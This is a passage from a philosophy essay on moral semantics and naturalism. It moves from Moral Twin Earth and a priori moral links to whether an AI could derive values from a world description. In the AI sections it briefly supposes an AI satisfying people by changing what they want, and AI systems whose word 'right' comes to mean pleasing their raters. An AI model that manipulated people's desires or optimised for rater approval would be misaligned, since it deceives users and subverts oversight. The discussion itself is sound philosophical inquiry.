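Chappell thinks that non-naturalists escape both arguments, since they can say that "good" refers in every world to goodness itself. But according to Franzén, the usual view is that non-naturalists struggle to explain why moral differences require non-moral ones, while naturalists can explain this easily. Expressivists might also be able to respect Chappell's intuition about the oracle. If we can judge other worlds by our own values when we consider them as counterfactual, we can presumably do the same when we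 suppose that one of them is our own. We would then condemn the sadists' cruelty even while supposing that we are the sadists.

### Whether a shared primary intension gives a common subject

Henning thinks his semantics also answers the Moral Twin Earth argument. He argues that we can reasonably interpret the inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth as engaged in the same kind of pursuit as we are. Their words and ours then refer to the best candidate for satisfying this common pursuit.

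Chappell denies that fully informed people could go on interpreting one another in this way. Suppose everyone on Earth wants the greatest total happiness, while the people of Moral Twin Earth are largely indifferent to it and ultimately want to obey the Ten Commandments. Once both sides know this, they have no common pursuit at the level of ultimate goals. Their moral words may still share a primary intension, roughly *whatever the speaker's community pursues*, but that doesn't guarantee that they are talking about the same thing. "Water" has the same primary intension on Earth and on Putnam's Twin Earth, yet the two peoples use it to talk about different liquids.

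He is right that a shared primary intension is not enough for disagreement. If one patient says "I am in pain" and another says "I am not", they use "I" with the same primary intension but do not contradict each other, because a primary intension is a function from centred worlds and the two patients are at different centres. An Earthling and a Twin Earthling can likewise apply the same function to different centres and arrive at different properties, so "Ana acted rightly" can be true when one of them says it and false when the other does.

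Henning might try to give both peoples the same centre by counting everyone who joins in moral discussion as a member of "our" community. Their words would then have the same referent, and they really would contradict each other about Ana. But if half of this larger community wants happiness and half wants obedience, it is hard to see which property their attitudes jointly favour, so there might be no fact about Ana for them to disagree about. It would also be strange if contact with another planet could change what "right" refers to on ours.

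The proposal works better for people who do not yet know what they ultimately care about. Early in the argument over Ana, each side can reasonably suppose that further reflection would bring them to agree, so they have a reason to keep talking. The proposal does not explain why they would still seem to disagree after learning that reflection would not bring them to agree.

Sean Holland has extended the Moral Twin Earth argument to theories that model moral properties on colours and explain them by people's responses. *Problems for moral twin earth arguments* replies that the extension depends on Holland's choice of target, a theory that ties moral value directly to responses. This reply is unlikely to help Henning, because although attitudes in his semantics fix the reference of moral words rather than define moral properties, the reference at each centre still depends on the attitudes there.

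If a shared primary intension yields the same property at every centre, speakers on both planets are talking about the same thing, however much their attitudes differ. So a naturalist who could find a condition that selects one property everywhere would have an answer to both Moral Twin Earth and the oracle.

### Asymmetry and scrutability

None of this shows that moral truths cannot be derived a priori from a description of the world. The symmetry argument targets the claim that moral words are like "water", and truths about water are the standard example of truths that can be derived this way. If "right" worked as Henning or Boyd proposed, we could derive a verdict on Ana from D1 and the opposite verdict from D2. Chappell makes the same point about colour words. Truths about redness in a world can be derivable even if its people are hopelessly ignorant of what redness is there, as long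 as *we* could work it out from full information about their world, assuming that world is actual.

If he is right about symmetry, the derivation of Ana's rightness from D1 starts from a false premise about reference. A conclusion can still be true when an argument for it fails, and the 2006 post contains another argument for a priori moral conditionals, which needs no theory of reference:

1. Suppose that moral realism is true and that Ana acts rightly in W1. Moral facts supervene on non-moral ones, so "if D1, then Ana acted rightly" is true in every counterfactual world.
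2. By symmetry, it is also true in every world considered as actual.
3. So it is a priori.

The argument assumes that D1 is complete and uses only symmetric terms, which is roughly what PQTI was designed to provide. The last step also uses Chalmers's principle linking primary intensions to the a priori. A hardline realist who thinks that some moral truths are beyond even an ideal reasoner would reject that principle for ethics. In 2021 Chappell stated the conclusion more carefully, saying that conditionals like this are a priori *if anyone can know them at all*.

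Symmetry therefore means that D1 need not include facts about language. Ida could judge what Ana did without knowing what regulates the word "right" in her community or which world she lives in. But the argument does not determine what she should judge. If Ana did not act rightly in W1, the same three steps show that "if D1, then Ana did *not* act rightly" is a priori. Ida and Tom could both accept the argument and still disagree about which of the two conditionals it establishes.

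## Can a naturalist do without any a priori link?

Ida and Tom know everything in D1, reason flawlessly and still disagree about whether Ana acted rightly. Naturalists have looked for something that would let them settle the matter by reasoning from D1, such as causal regulation, shared moral beliefs or attitudes. A more radical naturalist denies that there is any such thing. On her view, being right is a natural property, say maximising welfare, and Ana's act has that property, but nobody could infer a priori from D1 that Ana acted rightly. Tom is therefore wrong about Ana, although he has not misused a word, made a logical error or overlooked a non-moral fact.

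This naturalist gives up the comparison with water, because truths about water do seem to follow from a full description of the world. She can agree that learning which world is actual should not change anyone's verdict on Ana. But *Against Synthetic Ethical Naturalism* moves from this symmetry to analytic naturalism by assuming that every sentence true in all worlds considered as actual is a priori, and she rejects that principle. She thinks "being right is maximising welfare" is true in all worlds considered as actual, but that we cannot discover this by reflection.

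### The parallel with pain

Many physicalists take a similar position on the mind. They hold that pain is a state of the brain, although no physical description of a person implies a priori that she is in pain. Frank Jackson's story about Mary shows why they need to say something like this. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black and white room and learned every general physical fact about colour vision from books and screens. When she first sees a red rose, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. If she already knew all the physical facts, some facts seem not to be physical. The most popular reply among physicalists is that she has learned an old fact in a new way.

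Physicalists originally compared Mary's discovery to the discovery that water is H2O. Yetter-Chappell and Chappell explain why most philosophers of mind now think this comparison fails. Someone with all the physical information could infer that water is H2O, but Mary, who has that information, cannot infer what red looks like.

Saying that Mary lacked a concept is not enough either. If someone shows her a sheet of red paper in her room without telling her its colour, she can think of the experience as "this", but she still learns something when she hears that a ripe tomato is this colour. Physicalists therefore say that the two kinds of concept are isolated from each other, so that a person can have both, along with all the physical information, and be unable to tell that they pick out the same brain state. On one theory, this is because a concept like Mary's "this" uses the experience itself,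 so no description of the brain leads to the concept.

### Two concepts of one property

Yetter-Chappell and Chappell, who are not naturalists themselves, think a moral version of this reply is the naturalist's most promising option. According to their moral concept strategy, no reference-fixing condition links a moral concept to a natural concept of the same property, and the two concepts differ only in how they work in thought.

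Yetter-Chappell and Chappell suggest that a concept might be moral because of how it guides action and its ties to feelings such as guilt, obligation and righteous anger. Someone who concludes that breaking a promise would be wrong has begun to decide against it, and will probably feel guilty if she does it anyway, whereas concluding that it would reduce welfare is only a prediction about its effects. If this is the whole difference between the two concepts, a person could fully understand both and have no way to reason from one to the other. Moore's question would stay open to her whatever she learned about the world, even if both concepts picked out the same property.

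This is a good answer to Moore. Brooks (2019), in *General Arguments against Ethical Naturalism*, states the open question argument with a premise that amounts to the semantic test for properties that Brink identified, and the strategy explains how that premise could be false. Matt Bedke, in *What Normativity Cannot Be*, seeks a better defence of Derek Parfit's claim that our concepts rule out identities between normative and natural properties. (Normative claims include moral claims and others about what people ought to do or believe.) Bedke argues that the best defence needs the highly controversial assumption that normative concepts reveal the nature of the properties they ascribe. A naturalist should deny this assumption. She then has to accept only that people can fully understand "right" without knowing what rightness is, which synthetic naturalists have always said.

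But moral concepts may not be as isolated as Mary's. Imagine "Moral-Mary", who knows all the natural truths and has just acquired moral concepts. Yetter-Chappell and Chappell argue that whether she could work out which acts are right depends on what kind of rationality she has. If she is merely consistent, logically flawless and competent with her concepts, she could not, because consequentialism and its rivals are all coherent. If she also has the correct rational insights, she could, since most philosophers think that basic moral principles are a priori if anyone can know them at all. Rational insight would not, however, tell the original Mary what red looks like.

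A moderate naturalist can therefore say that we can get from non-moral truths to moral ones by reasoning, though not just by understanding the words. The link would be a synthetic a priori truth. The radical naturalist denies that there is any a priori link, so she has to treat moral concepts as just as isolated as concepts of experience.

Both naturalists can use the strategy to answer the Moral Twin Earth argument. Suppose that moral words refer to whatever people with the correct rational insights would pick out, and that having those insights is the natural property of having a utilitarian outlook. "Right" then refers to maximising happiness on both planets, and the Twin Earthlings are mistaken about what is right. A critic will ask why the correct outlook is utilitarian and not Kantian. The naturalist replies that nobody can explain this in purely natural terms. The moral facts are natural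 facts, but people need moral concepts to understand both those facts and why their moral words refer as they do.

This reply reverses Boyd's order of explanation. Boyd hoped to learn what goodness is by finding out which property regulates "good". On the moral concept strategy, "right" refers to maximising happiness *because* that is what being right is. A Kantian naturalist could say the same about her own candidate property. The strategy therefore lets the two peoples talk about the same thing, but it doesn't help either discover what that thing is.

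Yetter-Chappell and Chappell also admit that they offer only a sketch, and that a naturalist still needs an account of moral concepts that would make the gap unbridgeable. That account will be harder to give than the physicalist's account of phenomenal concepts. Mary's concept picks out the experience she is having as she looks at the paper. But if a moral concept gets its identity from guiding action and from feelings like guilt, it is unclear why it should pick out maximising welfare when its user feels guided towards keeping promises.

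### Differences in thought and differences in properties

Williamson (2021), in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism*, offers a more general reason not to infer a difference between properties from a difference between thoughts. He defends a theory on which properties are identical if and only if, necessarily, the same things have them:

□∀Q∀Q\*(Q = Q\* ↔ □∀x(Qx ↔ Q\*x))

If properties that necessarily belong to the same things are identical, then being three-sided and being three-angled are one property of triangles, although sides are not angles and the two expressions play different parts in our reasoning. Similarly, "furze" and "gorse" name the same shrub, but someone who learns the words at different times of year may not realise this. She would learn something from being told "Furze is gorse", though the sentence states no further fact about the plant. By the same principle, if, necessarily,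 acts are right exactly when they maximise welfare, being right *is* maximising welfare. Williamson concludes that the difference between the normative and the non-normative is "cognitive rather than metaphysical".

One drawback of this theory is that all necessary truths state the same fact. If torturing for fun is necessarily wrong, then the fact that it is wrong is the same fact as that 7 is prime, which Williamson calls "strange, but true". Philosophers who individuate properties more finely can say that wrongly torturing someone for fun differs from torturing someone for fun, because only wrongly torturing them involves wrongness, even if nobody could do one without the other. Williamson answers that such theories are vastly more complicated and explain very little more.

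Even if Williamson is right, a naturalist gains less than she might hope, because a non-naturalist who thinks that acts are necessarily right exactly when they maximise welfare would have to accept the identity too. Williamson regards his theory as neutral between the two views, since giving a property a non-normative name does not show that it is "really" natural, just as giving it a normative name does not show that it is really normative. The theory blocks Moore's inference against the identity, but it does not help her find out which natural condition coincides with rightness.

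### Bedke on the missing entailment

In 2012, Bedke used the lack of an a priori link as an objection to naturalism. Bedke argued that if normative sentences describe how things are, the natural world is enough to make them true only if the meanings of words ensure that natural truths entail normative ones. The meanings of words don't ensure this, so the natural world is not enough. The argument applies to claims about what people ought to believe as well as to moral claims, so a naturalist cannot get from natural truths to moral ones by first deriving truths about what it is reasonable to believe.

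A naturalist should deny that the entailment has to come from meaning. Väyrynen (2021), in *Normative Naturalism on Its Own Terms*, argues that naturalism is at its core a claim about facts and properties, not about how people represent them. If the fact that Ana acted rightly just is the fact that she maximised welfare, her maximising welfare is enough to make "Ana acted rightly" true, whether or not anyone can work this out.

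Väyrynen also defends Sturgeon's view that rightness may have no non-normative name. A language has only countably many predicates, and there may be more natural properties than that, so whether a property is natural should not depend on its having a certain kind of name. Defenders of this view, which Jonathan Dancy calls "one-term naturalism", avoid objections to informative identities such as "being right is maximising welfare" because they need not propose any. But they need an account of what makes a property natural that does not rely on vocabulary. They must also allow that a complete non-moral description of the world might leave out some of its natural properties.

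By contrast, Tisthammer (2026), in *Folk Moral Semantics, Moral Naturalism, and Moral Descriptivism*, holds that whether morality is entirely part of the natural world depends at least partly on what we mean. Both positions are partly right. Whether maximising welfare is a natural property doesn't depend on what our words mean, but whether it is the property we call "right" depends on what "right" refers to.

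Denying Bedke's premise leaves the radical naturalist with no explanation, in natural terms, of why a word that people use as they use "right" refers to maximising welfare and not to keeping certain duties. She can fairly say that identities need no explanation, since nobody asks why Hesperus is Phosphorus once they know that both names refer to Venus. But people can explain how each name came to refer to Venus, and she has no comparable explanation for "right".

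### Hambly's regress

Hambly, in *The Normative Property Dualism Argument*, argues that identities between normative and natural properties cannot be a posteriori. The argument adapts an objection to the identity of experiences with brain states that goes back to Max Black and that Stephen White has developed. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose that every normative property is identical with a natural property, and that these identities are a posteriori.
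2. Then being what one ought to do is, say, maximising happiness, and this identity is a posteriori.
3. To explain how someone can rationally disbelieve an a posteriori identity, we must specify a possible world that captures how she takes things to be.
4. Someone can rationally disbelieve that being what one ought to do is maximising happiness.
5. So there is a possible world that captures how she takes things to be.
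6. In that world, the property she associates with being what one ought to do and the property she associates with maximising happiness do not go together.
7. She would describe the property she associates with being what one ought to do either in normative terms or in non-normative terms.
8. She would not describe it in non-normative terms, given that analytic naturalism is false.
9. If she would describe it in normative terms, an infinite regress follows.
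10. We should reject a theory that leads to this regress.
11. So we should reject the supposition in step 1.

Step 3 generalises from familiar cases. Someone who denies that Hesperus is Phosphorus thinks that the first heavenly body visible in the evening is not the last one visible in the morning. There are possible worlds where that is true, although there are none where Hesperus is not Phosphorus. Step 4 should be uncontroversial, because Hambly could run the argument with someone who merely withholds belief. If establishing the identity requires empirical evidence, a person who lacks that evidence is justified in withholding belief.

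For step 8, suppose Ida thinks of what she ought to do as whatever has the property that causally regulates "ought". She could then find that property in D1 and infer what she ought to do, so there would be an a priori link after all. For step 9, suppose she thinks of it as what is fitting to intend. Being fitting to intend is a normative property, so by step 1 it is identical with some natural property, and someone can rationally disbelieve *that* identity. To explain this disbelief we need another normative property, and so on. Since people do not have infinitely many ways of representing what they ought to do, Hambly concludes that the regress is vicious.

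Ned Block's case of Paderewski challenges the idea that two ways of thinking require two properties. A man believes there were two famous Poles called Paderewski, a politician and a composer. Later he forgets everything that distinguished them but still thinks of them as two people. Hambly replies that the man needed different properties to form the two ideas. In any case, a possible world with two famous Poles of that name captures his belief.

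A naturalist might compare moral ignorance with ignorance of who or where one is, which may not require two properties either. Hambly answers with a point from Chalmers. Someone who knows all the physical facts may not know whether she is in Australia or America, if both places contain exact duplicates of her surroundings. An observer who knows where each person is has nothing more to learn about her situation. Moral ignorance is different, because an observer who knows every natural fact about her may be as unsure as she is about what she ought to do.

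Janice Dowell and David Sobel suggest that people might pick out the property of being what one ought to do by a feature it has only contingently. For example, two people might think of it as the property shared by certain acts they both endorse. They would have learned this connection from experience, so it would provide no a priori link. Hambly convincingly replies that to learn that those acts share the property of being what one ought to do, the two people must already have had another way of thinking about that property.

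The best premise for a naturalist to deny is step 3. Hambly admits that the argument does not conclusively establish it, and challenges opponents to explain how disbelief can be rational when no possible world captures it. Angra's example of two descriptions of one infinite ordinal helps somewhat, since a mathematician could reasonably doubt that they match even though no possible world captures the doubt. But a proof would remove this doubt, whereas the radical naturalist thinks that Tom's disbelief could survive any amount of reasoning. To explain his disbelief, she has to appeal to the isolation of moral concepts, on which Tom's concept of what he ought to do and his concept of welfare work so differently that he can rationally apply one without the other. She must therefore accept a kind of rational disbelief that has no clear parallel outside the philosophy of mind, and rely on a theory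 of moral concepts that has only been sketched.

Less radical naturalists have two easier options. They can say that the identities are synthetic but a priori, though Hambly knows of nobody who explicitly defends this view. Or they can give up the identities and say that natural facts fully ground the moral ones, which Hambly thinks is more promising.

### Whether morality alone could have been different

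Chalmers has argued that because we can conceive of a world physically just like ours but without consciousness, consciousness is not physical. Hattiangadi, in *Moral supervenience* (2018), applies similar reasoning to ethics. Let D be the complete natural description of our world and M a moral truth:

1. Even an ideal reasoner can conceive of D being true and M false.
2. If this is conceivable, it is possible.
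3. So two worlds could be exactly alike in all natural respects and differ morally.

Suppose that utilitarianism is true and a trolley driver is permitted to kill one person to save five. Hattiangadi argues that we can conceive of a scenario with all the same natural facts in which deontology is true and the driver is not permitted to do this, since deontologists would be mistaken about our world but not conceptually confused. To show that this scenario is also possible, she argues that moral words do not work like "water". When we seem to conceive of water that is not H2O, we are really conceiving of a world where another liquid fills the lakes. We cannot redescribe the trolley scenario in this way, she argues, because moral words pick out the same properties whichever world is actual.

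Hattiangadi assumes non-naturalism and recommends that non-naturalists accept the conclusion. On that view, basic moral principles could have been different, as many philosophers think the laws of nature could have been. But the conclusion would refute naturalism. If being right is maximising welfare, for example, there cannot be a world where an act maximises welfare and is not right.

Hambly doubts the first step because moral principles seem to be a priori. If an ideal reasoner could know a priori that acts that maximise welfare are right, she could rule out the deontological scenario. Yetter-Chappell and Chappell reject a moral conceivability argument for the same reason. This reply is strong, but only a moderate naturalist can use it, because such a principle would be an a priori link of the kind the radical naturalist denies.

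Evidence that moral principles are *not* a priori would not show that Hattiangadi is right. Lane (2018), in *A Critique of A Priori Moral Knowledge*, argues that people need a posteriori information to know at least one of the core moral propositions, which justify all the others. But if that information is non-moral, D already contains it, so the proposition might follow a priori from D even though nobody could know it by reflection alone.

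The radical naturalist has to deny the second step. She can say that the scenario where D1 is true and Ana acted wrongly is impossible, although no reasoner could discover this. Physicalists who think pain is a brain state say much the same about a world physically like ours but without consciousness. But she then cannot use Kripke's explanation of why some impossible things seem possible. She also has to admit that ideal reasoning is an unreliable guide to what is possible in ethics, which is awkward for anyone who tests moral theories against imaginary cases.

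### Moral knowledge with the description in hand

Brooks counts it as an advantage of naturalism that people might learn that an act is right in the same kinds of ways they learn about its other natural properties. The radical naturalist has trouble keeping this advantage. Hambly points out that anyone who says an identity is a posteriori has to say what evidence would support it, which requires some way of telling when the normative property is present. Neuroscientists can look for the brain state that accompanies pain because people can tell when they are in pain. Similarly, to find out which natural property accompanies rightness, someone must already be able to tell which acts are right.

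Suppose a reasoner has D1 and understands the word "right" but has no moral beliefs. She knows what happened to everyone and which acts people called right. No further observation could help her, because D1 already includes everything that anyone observes. If she could know from D1 that being right is maximising welfare, then by the frontloading argument she could know a priori that if D1, then being right is maximising welfare. The radical naturalist must therefore reject frontloading or concede that this reasoner could never learn what is right.

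People who already have moral beliefs are in a better position. In Lane's example, we may learn from statistics that drink-driving causes fatal accidents, but we also need a normative premise to conclude that it is impermissible, such as that causing fatal accidents is impermissible. Ida grew up believing that the suffering of sick children matters a great deal. If this belief is true and she acquired it reliably, perhaps because human needs shaped it as Boyd thought, she may know it, and she can get the rest of what she needs to judge Ana from D1. She can also use D1 to study how her moral beliefs arose and correct the ones that came from prejudice or false information. She has to rely on some moral beliefs to do this, just as people rely on their senses when they test their eyesight.

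Tom can do the same. He grew up believing that promises to the dying are sacred, and by that standard the history in D1 may show that his upbringing made him a good judge and Ida's made her a poor one. If being right is maximising welfare, Ida may know that Ana acted rightly, but she cannot demonstrate it to Tom. She also cannot find anything in D1 that favours her starting point over his without already relying on her own.

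A naturalist who thinks knowledge requires only a reliable connection with the truth can accept this result. One who thinks Ida also needs a reason she could recognise as better than Tom's must either conclude that neither of them knows or allow that reason alone can show which starting point is correct. If reason alone can show this, an ideal reasoner could work out from D1 what is right, and the naturalist would have brought back the a priori link.

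## Could an AI work out values from a description of the world?

Ida and Tom can live with their disagreement about Ana, but people who build powerful AI systems can't leave such disagreements open as easily, because a system will act on one answer or another. Its designers could write down values for it to follow, but people disagree about values, and even the ones they agree on are hard to state. It would help if the system could work out what is right from a full non-moral description of the world, as Chalmers's ideal reasoner works out that water is H2O.

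### Yudkowsky's fixed computation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on how to build AI that does what is right, has an account of what such an AI would look for. In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), he imagines a simple planning machine that saves a child from a train. The machine labels every outcome in which the child lives, then passes the label back along the chain of causes, first to flipping the switch that stops the train, then to pulling the string that flips the switch, and then to pressing the button that pulls the string. When the label reaches an action the machine can take, the machine takes it. Yudkowsky thinks "should" is how this kind of process feels from the inside.

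For the machine, the label stands for leading to the child's survival, but for a person it stands for a far more complicated computation. That computation takes into account whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else. It also includes the arguments that would change the person's mind if she heard them. Yudkowsky identifies being right with what this computation outputs, though nobody can write it down.

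He compares rightness to a remainder in arithmetic. Seventeen stones leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The remainder is not an extra ingredient of the stones, but anyone who says it is 3 is wrong. On this view, someone who finds out that Ana acted rightly may learn both an empirical fact about what her gift did for the children and a logical fact about what the computation yields for an act with those results.

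The computation does not take anyone's current wishes as an input. If someone slipped Yudkowsky a pill that made him want to kill people, killing them would still be wrong, because the result depends on whether anyone got killed, not on whether he wanted it. An AI that aimed to give people whatever they want could succeed by changing what they want, but that change would not in itself help an AI that applied the fixed computation.

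Yudkowsky also has an answer to Moore. If someone asks why this computation is the right one, he replies that "right" and "that big function" are "two different pointers to the same unverbalizable abstract computation". The person is then asking why A is A, but can't see this without being able to write the computation out. Like Michael Smith, he thinks a correct account of "right" need not look obvious.

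### Chappell's reading

Chappell interpreted this as a theory on which "right" rigidly refers to promoting certain goods, and does so because the speaker would desire those goods after suitable idealisation. This is close to Henning's view that attitudes fix the reference of moral words. Chappell's reading gives the verdict Yudkowsky wants about the pill, since Yudkowsky's actual desires fix the reference. But if it turned out that his idealised desires had favoured killing all along, "right" would refer to something that favours killing.

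Chappell objected that people can share the concept of a reason and still disagree fundamentally about what reasons there are. On his reading of the theory, people whose idealised values differed would be talking past each other, and everyone could know a priori that her own fundamental values are correct. A defender can reply that people are often mistaken about what they fundamentally value. That allows for some moral error, but not for having the wrong fundamental values, which is the error Chappell has in mind.

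Yudkowsky resisted the reading because he did not think he was talking about words. Someone who means Euclidean geometry by "numbers" is discussing another subject and has said nothing false. Similarly, if three people find a pie and a psychopath among them demands all of it, fairness is still a third each, whatever he means by "fair". Yudkowsky accepted that desires might explain how our concepts came to pick out these things without morality being *about* desires. But he wanted to explain this without the notion of reference.

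Someone who already carries out the computation can perhaps ignore how her words refer to it, but a designer can't, because she has to direct an AI to a computation that nobody can write down. She might describe it as "the computation that people approximate when they call acts right". That description is a reference-fixing condition, and it raises Chappell's questions again. The designer has to decide which people count, how far to idealise them and what to do if their computations differ.

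Yudkowsky hopes that human beings will mostly agree. He suggests that people who argue about what is right are comparing their approximations of what they would believe if they knew all the empirical facts and had a million years to think. If Ida and Tom would still disagree then, the designer's description fits two computations. Yudkowsky also denies that any moral argument could persuade every possible mind, including one that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips.

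### Estimating values instead of specifying them

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no fixed formal statement of human values can keep a highly capable AI aligned with them, partly because facts about behaviour do not determine what people ought to do. Moral realists might answer that a system could use such facts to track objective moral truths. Spizzirri replies that designers would then have to estimate moral truths instead of specifying values, and that realism does not supply a method for doing so. Realists disagree about which moral claims are true, and designers would not know whether their estimate had captured the moral facts or just the biases in their sample of human behaviour.

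This is a fair complaint about realism in general. But Spizzirri's examples of realists are Derek Parfit, T. M. Scanlon and Russ Shafer-Landau, none of whom is a Cornell realist. Boyd's theory does suggest a method, which is to find out what property regulates the use of moral words.

A complete description of the world would also remove some of the uncertainty that Spizzirri describes. When someone prefers one answer from an AI to another, she may be expressing a deep commitment, following a whim, conforming to others or misunderstanding the options. Her choice looks the same in every case. The description would distinguish these cases because it would include what she was thinking. But to learn from it whether the thing she was committed to was good, an AI would still need something like a reference-fixing condition.

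One proposal in AI safety is to answer the question by experiment. Researchers would build an AI that studies the world as a scientist does, then inspect its beliefs. Finding a belief like "pain is bad" would support naturalism, while finding only a record of human preferences would count against it. The result would be hard to interpret, because what it could show depends on what the system started with. A system that had read human text might have copied the belief from it, and a system that had no exposure to moral language might have all the relevant facts about pain without describing any of it as bad.

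### Four starting points

The comparison below is based on the arguments about reference, but none of these writers uses this classification. The comparison assumes that the AI reasons flawlessly.

| The AI's starting point | What it can derive | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A full description and the reference-fixing condition | What rightness is and which acts are right | In practice, both the full description and a condition that withstands the objections |
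| A full description without the condition | All the non-moral facts, including what people call right | A way to get from "people call it right" to "it is right" |
| The word "right", inherited from human text | Nothing from the word alone, although sentences containing it may be true | A way to find out what the word refers to |
| A full description and the word, with no a priori link between them | Whatever follows from the description and the moral beliefs the AI already has | A neutral reason to start from those moral beliefs |

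### With the condition and without it

If causal regulation fixes the reference of "right" and an AI in W1 knows this a priori, the AI could conclude from D1 that Ana acted rightly. But it would have to interpret what people say without relying on moral truths, and Hunt's objection leaves it in doubt whether the AI can do that.

No real AI will have D1, so it would have to estimate which world it lives in. Suppose it is 70% confident that it lives in W1 and 30% confident in W2. If it is certain of the causal theory, it should be 70% confident that Ana acted rightly, and more evidence about people could bring it close to certainty.

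Suppose the AI is 50% confident in the causal theory, and that whether the theory is correct is independent of which world the AI lives in. The causal theory then contributes 35 percentage points to its confidence that Ana acted rightly. The rival theories contribute between 0 and 50 points, depending on what they imply about Ana, so the total lies between 35% and 85%. If the AI became certain that it lives in W1, the range would be 50% to 100%, which is just as wide. To narrow the range, the AI needs evidence about which theory of reference is correct, or about what the rival theories imply.

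An AI with D1 but no reference-fixing condition could still predict that Ida will call Ana's act right and that Tom will not, and what each would say after years of reflection. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, distinguish several kinds of values that designers might want an AI to follow. This AI could work out the values that can be specified in descriptive psychological terms, such as what people would prefer if they were fully informed. Other values are specified indirectly through a normative concept, such as "whatever the concept of good picks out", and the AI could not work these out because it has no way to tell what the concept picks out.

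The AI might try to recover the condition by studying speakers. D1 contains enough about Ida to show how she would apply "right" to any world she took to be actual, so the AI could fill in the diagonal of the table for her use of the word. On Chalmers and Jackson's account of understanding, this would give the AI the word's primary intension for her. But the AI would need a reason to accept their account. It would also get a different diagonal for Tom.

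### Inheriting a word from human text

Language models learn moral words from text that people have written, so they might be able to refer to rightness without knowing what it is. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) defend the possibility of this kind of reference with the example of Luke, a logic student. Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano. His one substantive belief about Peano fits Gödel, but he still refers to Peano because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would not have said anything, because nothing connects their marks to that community's use of the name.

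A language model's training text has a history too, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for the model's words to refer, even if the model has no access to that history. They think the main question is whether the model belongs to the relevant speech community, and they leave it open.

If "right" refers to maximising welfare in W1, a model there might therefore make a true statement with the sentence "Ana acted rightly", but it would not know why the statement was true. Luke cannot find out who Peano was by thinking about the name. He has to trace the name's history, and he can do that only because he has some idea of which parts of the history matter. Similarly, to discover what "right" refers to, a model would need to know which facts about human usage determine the word's reference, and it would not learn this just by inheriting the word.

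Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that the model has said anything, because they think meaning requires intentions. When a person says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention settles whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. "Right" is ambiguous too, since it can mean a direction or a legal claim. Even borrowing a word's reference from other speakers requires an intention. In Kripke's example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models lack even the unreflective intentions that children have.

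Part of their evidence is that a model encodes "bat" as the same string of numbers whichever meaning the word has in context. This is true only of the model's first step. Later steps adjust those numbers to the surrounding words, so the model can distinguish the meanings. That weakens the evidence, although distinguishing meanings is not the same as intending one.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can learn from a model's outputs by interpreting them as if a competent speaker had produced them. Ida could therefore read "Ana acted rightly" as a sentence in her own language and consider whether it is true. The dispute about meaning affects whether the AI has made a moral claim, but it has much less bearing on whether Ida should trust the output, which depends on how the model produced it.

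### If there is no a priori link

If the radical naturalist is right, an AI with D1 would have to start from moral beliefs it had learned from people and improve them, as Ida and Tom do. It could check them against the consequences of every policy anyone has tried, and would do this far better than any human.

However fast and thorough it was, an AI would still need moral beliefs to start from, and one that learned them from people like Ida might disagree about Ana with one that learned them from people like Tom. Running a million copies of either AI would not show which was right, since all the copies would start from the same beliefs. The quality of an AI's conclusions would therefore depend on the quality of the human moral beliefs it learned.

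### Whether human moral beliefs are good evidence

Evolutionary debunking arguments give a reason to distrust those beliefs. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that this belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to Dale and Saad, debunkers think natural selection has affected our values in a similar way, by favouring values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

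A global debunking argument targets all our moral beliefs. Dale and Saad point out that if such an argument succeeds, designers can't avoid the problem by telling an AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, because the argument also targets the belief that an AI should follow that theory. They consider global arguments the least plausible kind, since it may be more reasonable to reject such an argument than to give up so many beliefs. Local arguments target particular beliefs, such as the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer or that human interests matter more than those of other animals.

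Evolutionary explanations of particular values would not by themselves allow an AI to choose between Ida and Tom. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that such explanations undermine egoism but not impartial concern for everyone's good. An AI might similarly find that Tom's attachment to promises arose because it helped small groups to cooperate, while Ida's concern for strangers' children has no such explanation. But to conclude that evolution led Tom away from the truth, the AI would need some idea of what the truth is. If keeping promises is more important than welfare, evolution happened to lead Tom towards the truth.

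These arguments have a different effect if causal regulation fixes reference, because evolution would have helped determine what moral words refer to as well as what people believe about it. If human needs shaped both, as Boyd thought, an evolutionary explanation of our moral beliefs may be part of the reason to think they are roughly true. If group loyalty had regulated moral words instead, they would refer to something about group loyalty. Sinhababu's example of a history dominated by prejudice suggests people would not accept that result.

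Dale and Saad warn that making moral facts depend on attitudes does not remove the problem either. Suppose the moral facts are whatever people's moral attitudes would settle into after fully informed reflection, and someone believes that wasting food is always wrong. If certain facts about evolution mean that reflection would eliminate her belief, evidence for those facts is evidence against it. An AI that treated her present attitudes as the moral truth would get this wrong.

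### Whose use of "good" counts

When "good" or "right" refers to whatever regulates *our* use of the word, the reasoner has to know who "we" are. A centred world provides this information by marking an individual. If that individual is a human speaker in W1, "right" refers to maximising welfare, but if it is an AI, what "right" refers to depends on whether the AI belongs to the same speech community as those humans.

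If AI systems came to use "right" mostly among themselves, and pleasing the people who rate their answers regulated that use, then on the causal theory the word in their language would refer to pleasing the raters. This would be a real case of Moral Twin Earth. A designer who asked such a system whether Ana acted rightly might instead get a true answer about whether Ana's action pleased the raters.

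The designer could avoid this by asking what "right" refers to *as people in W1 use it*. The AI could answer as a linguist would, without any moral concepts of its own. If it replied that the word refers to maximising welfare, Ida could conclude that being right is maximising welfare, because "right" is her own word. On the causal theory, she would have learned a moral truth, although the AI had supplied only a fact about English.

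This makes human usage central but doesn't settle which human usage counts. Mandelkern and Linzen agree that a language model may belong to many speech communities, because its training data come from many. They also agree that its words may therefore have no determinate reference, and add that the same is true of people to a lesser degree.

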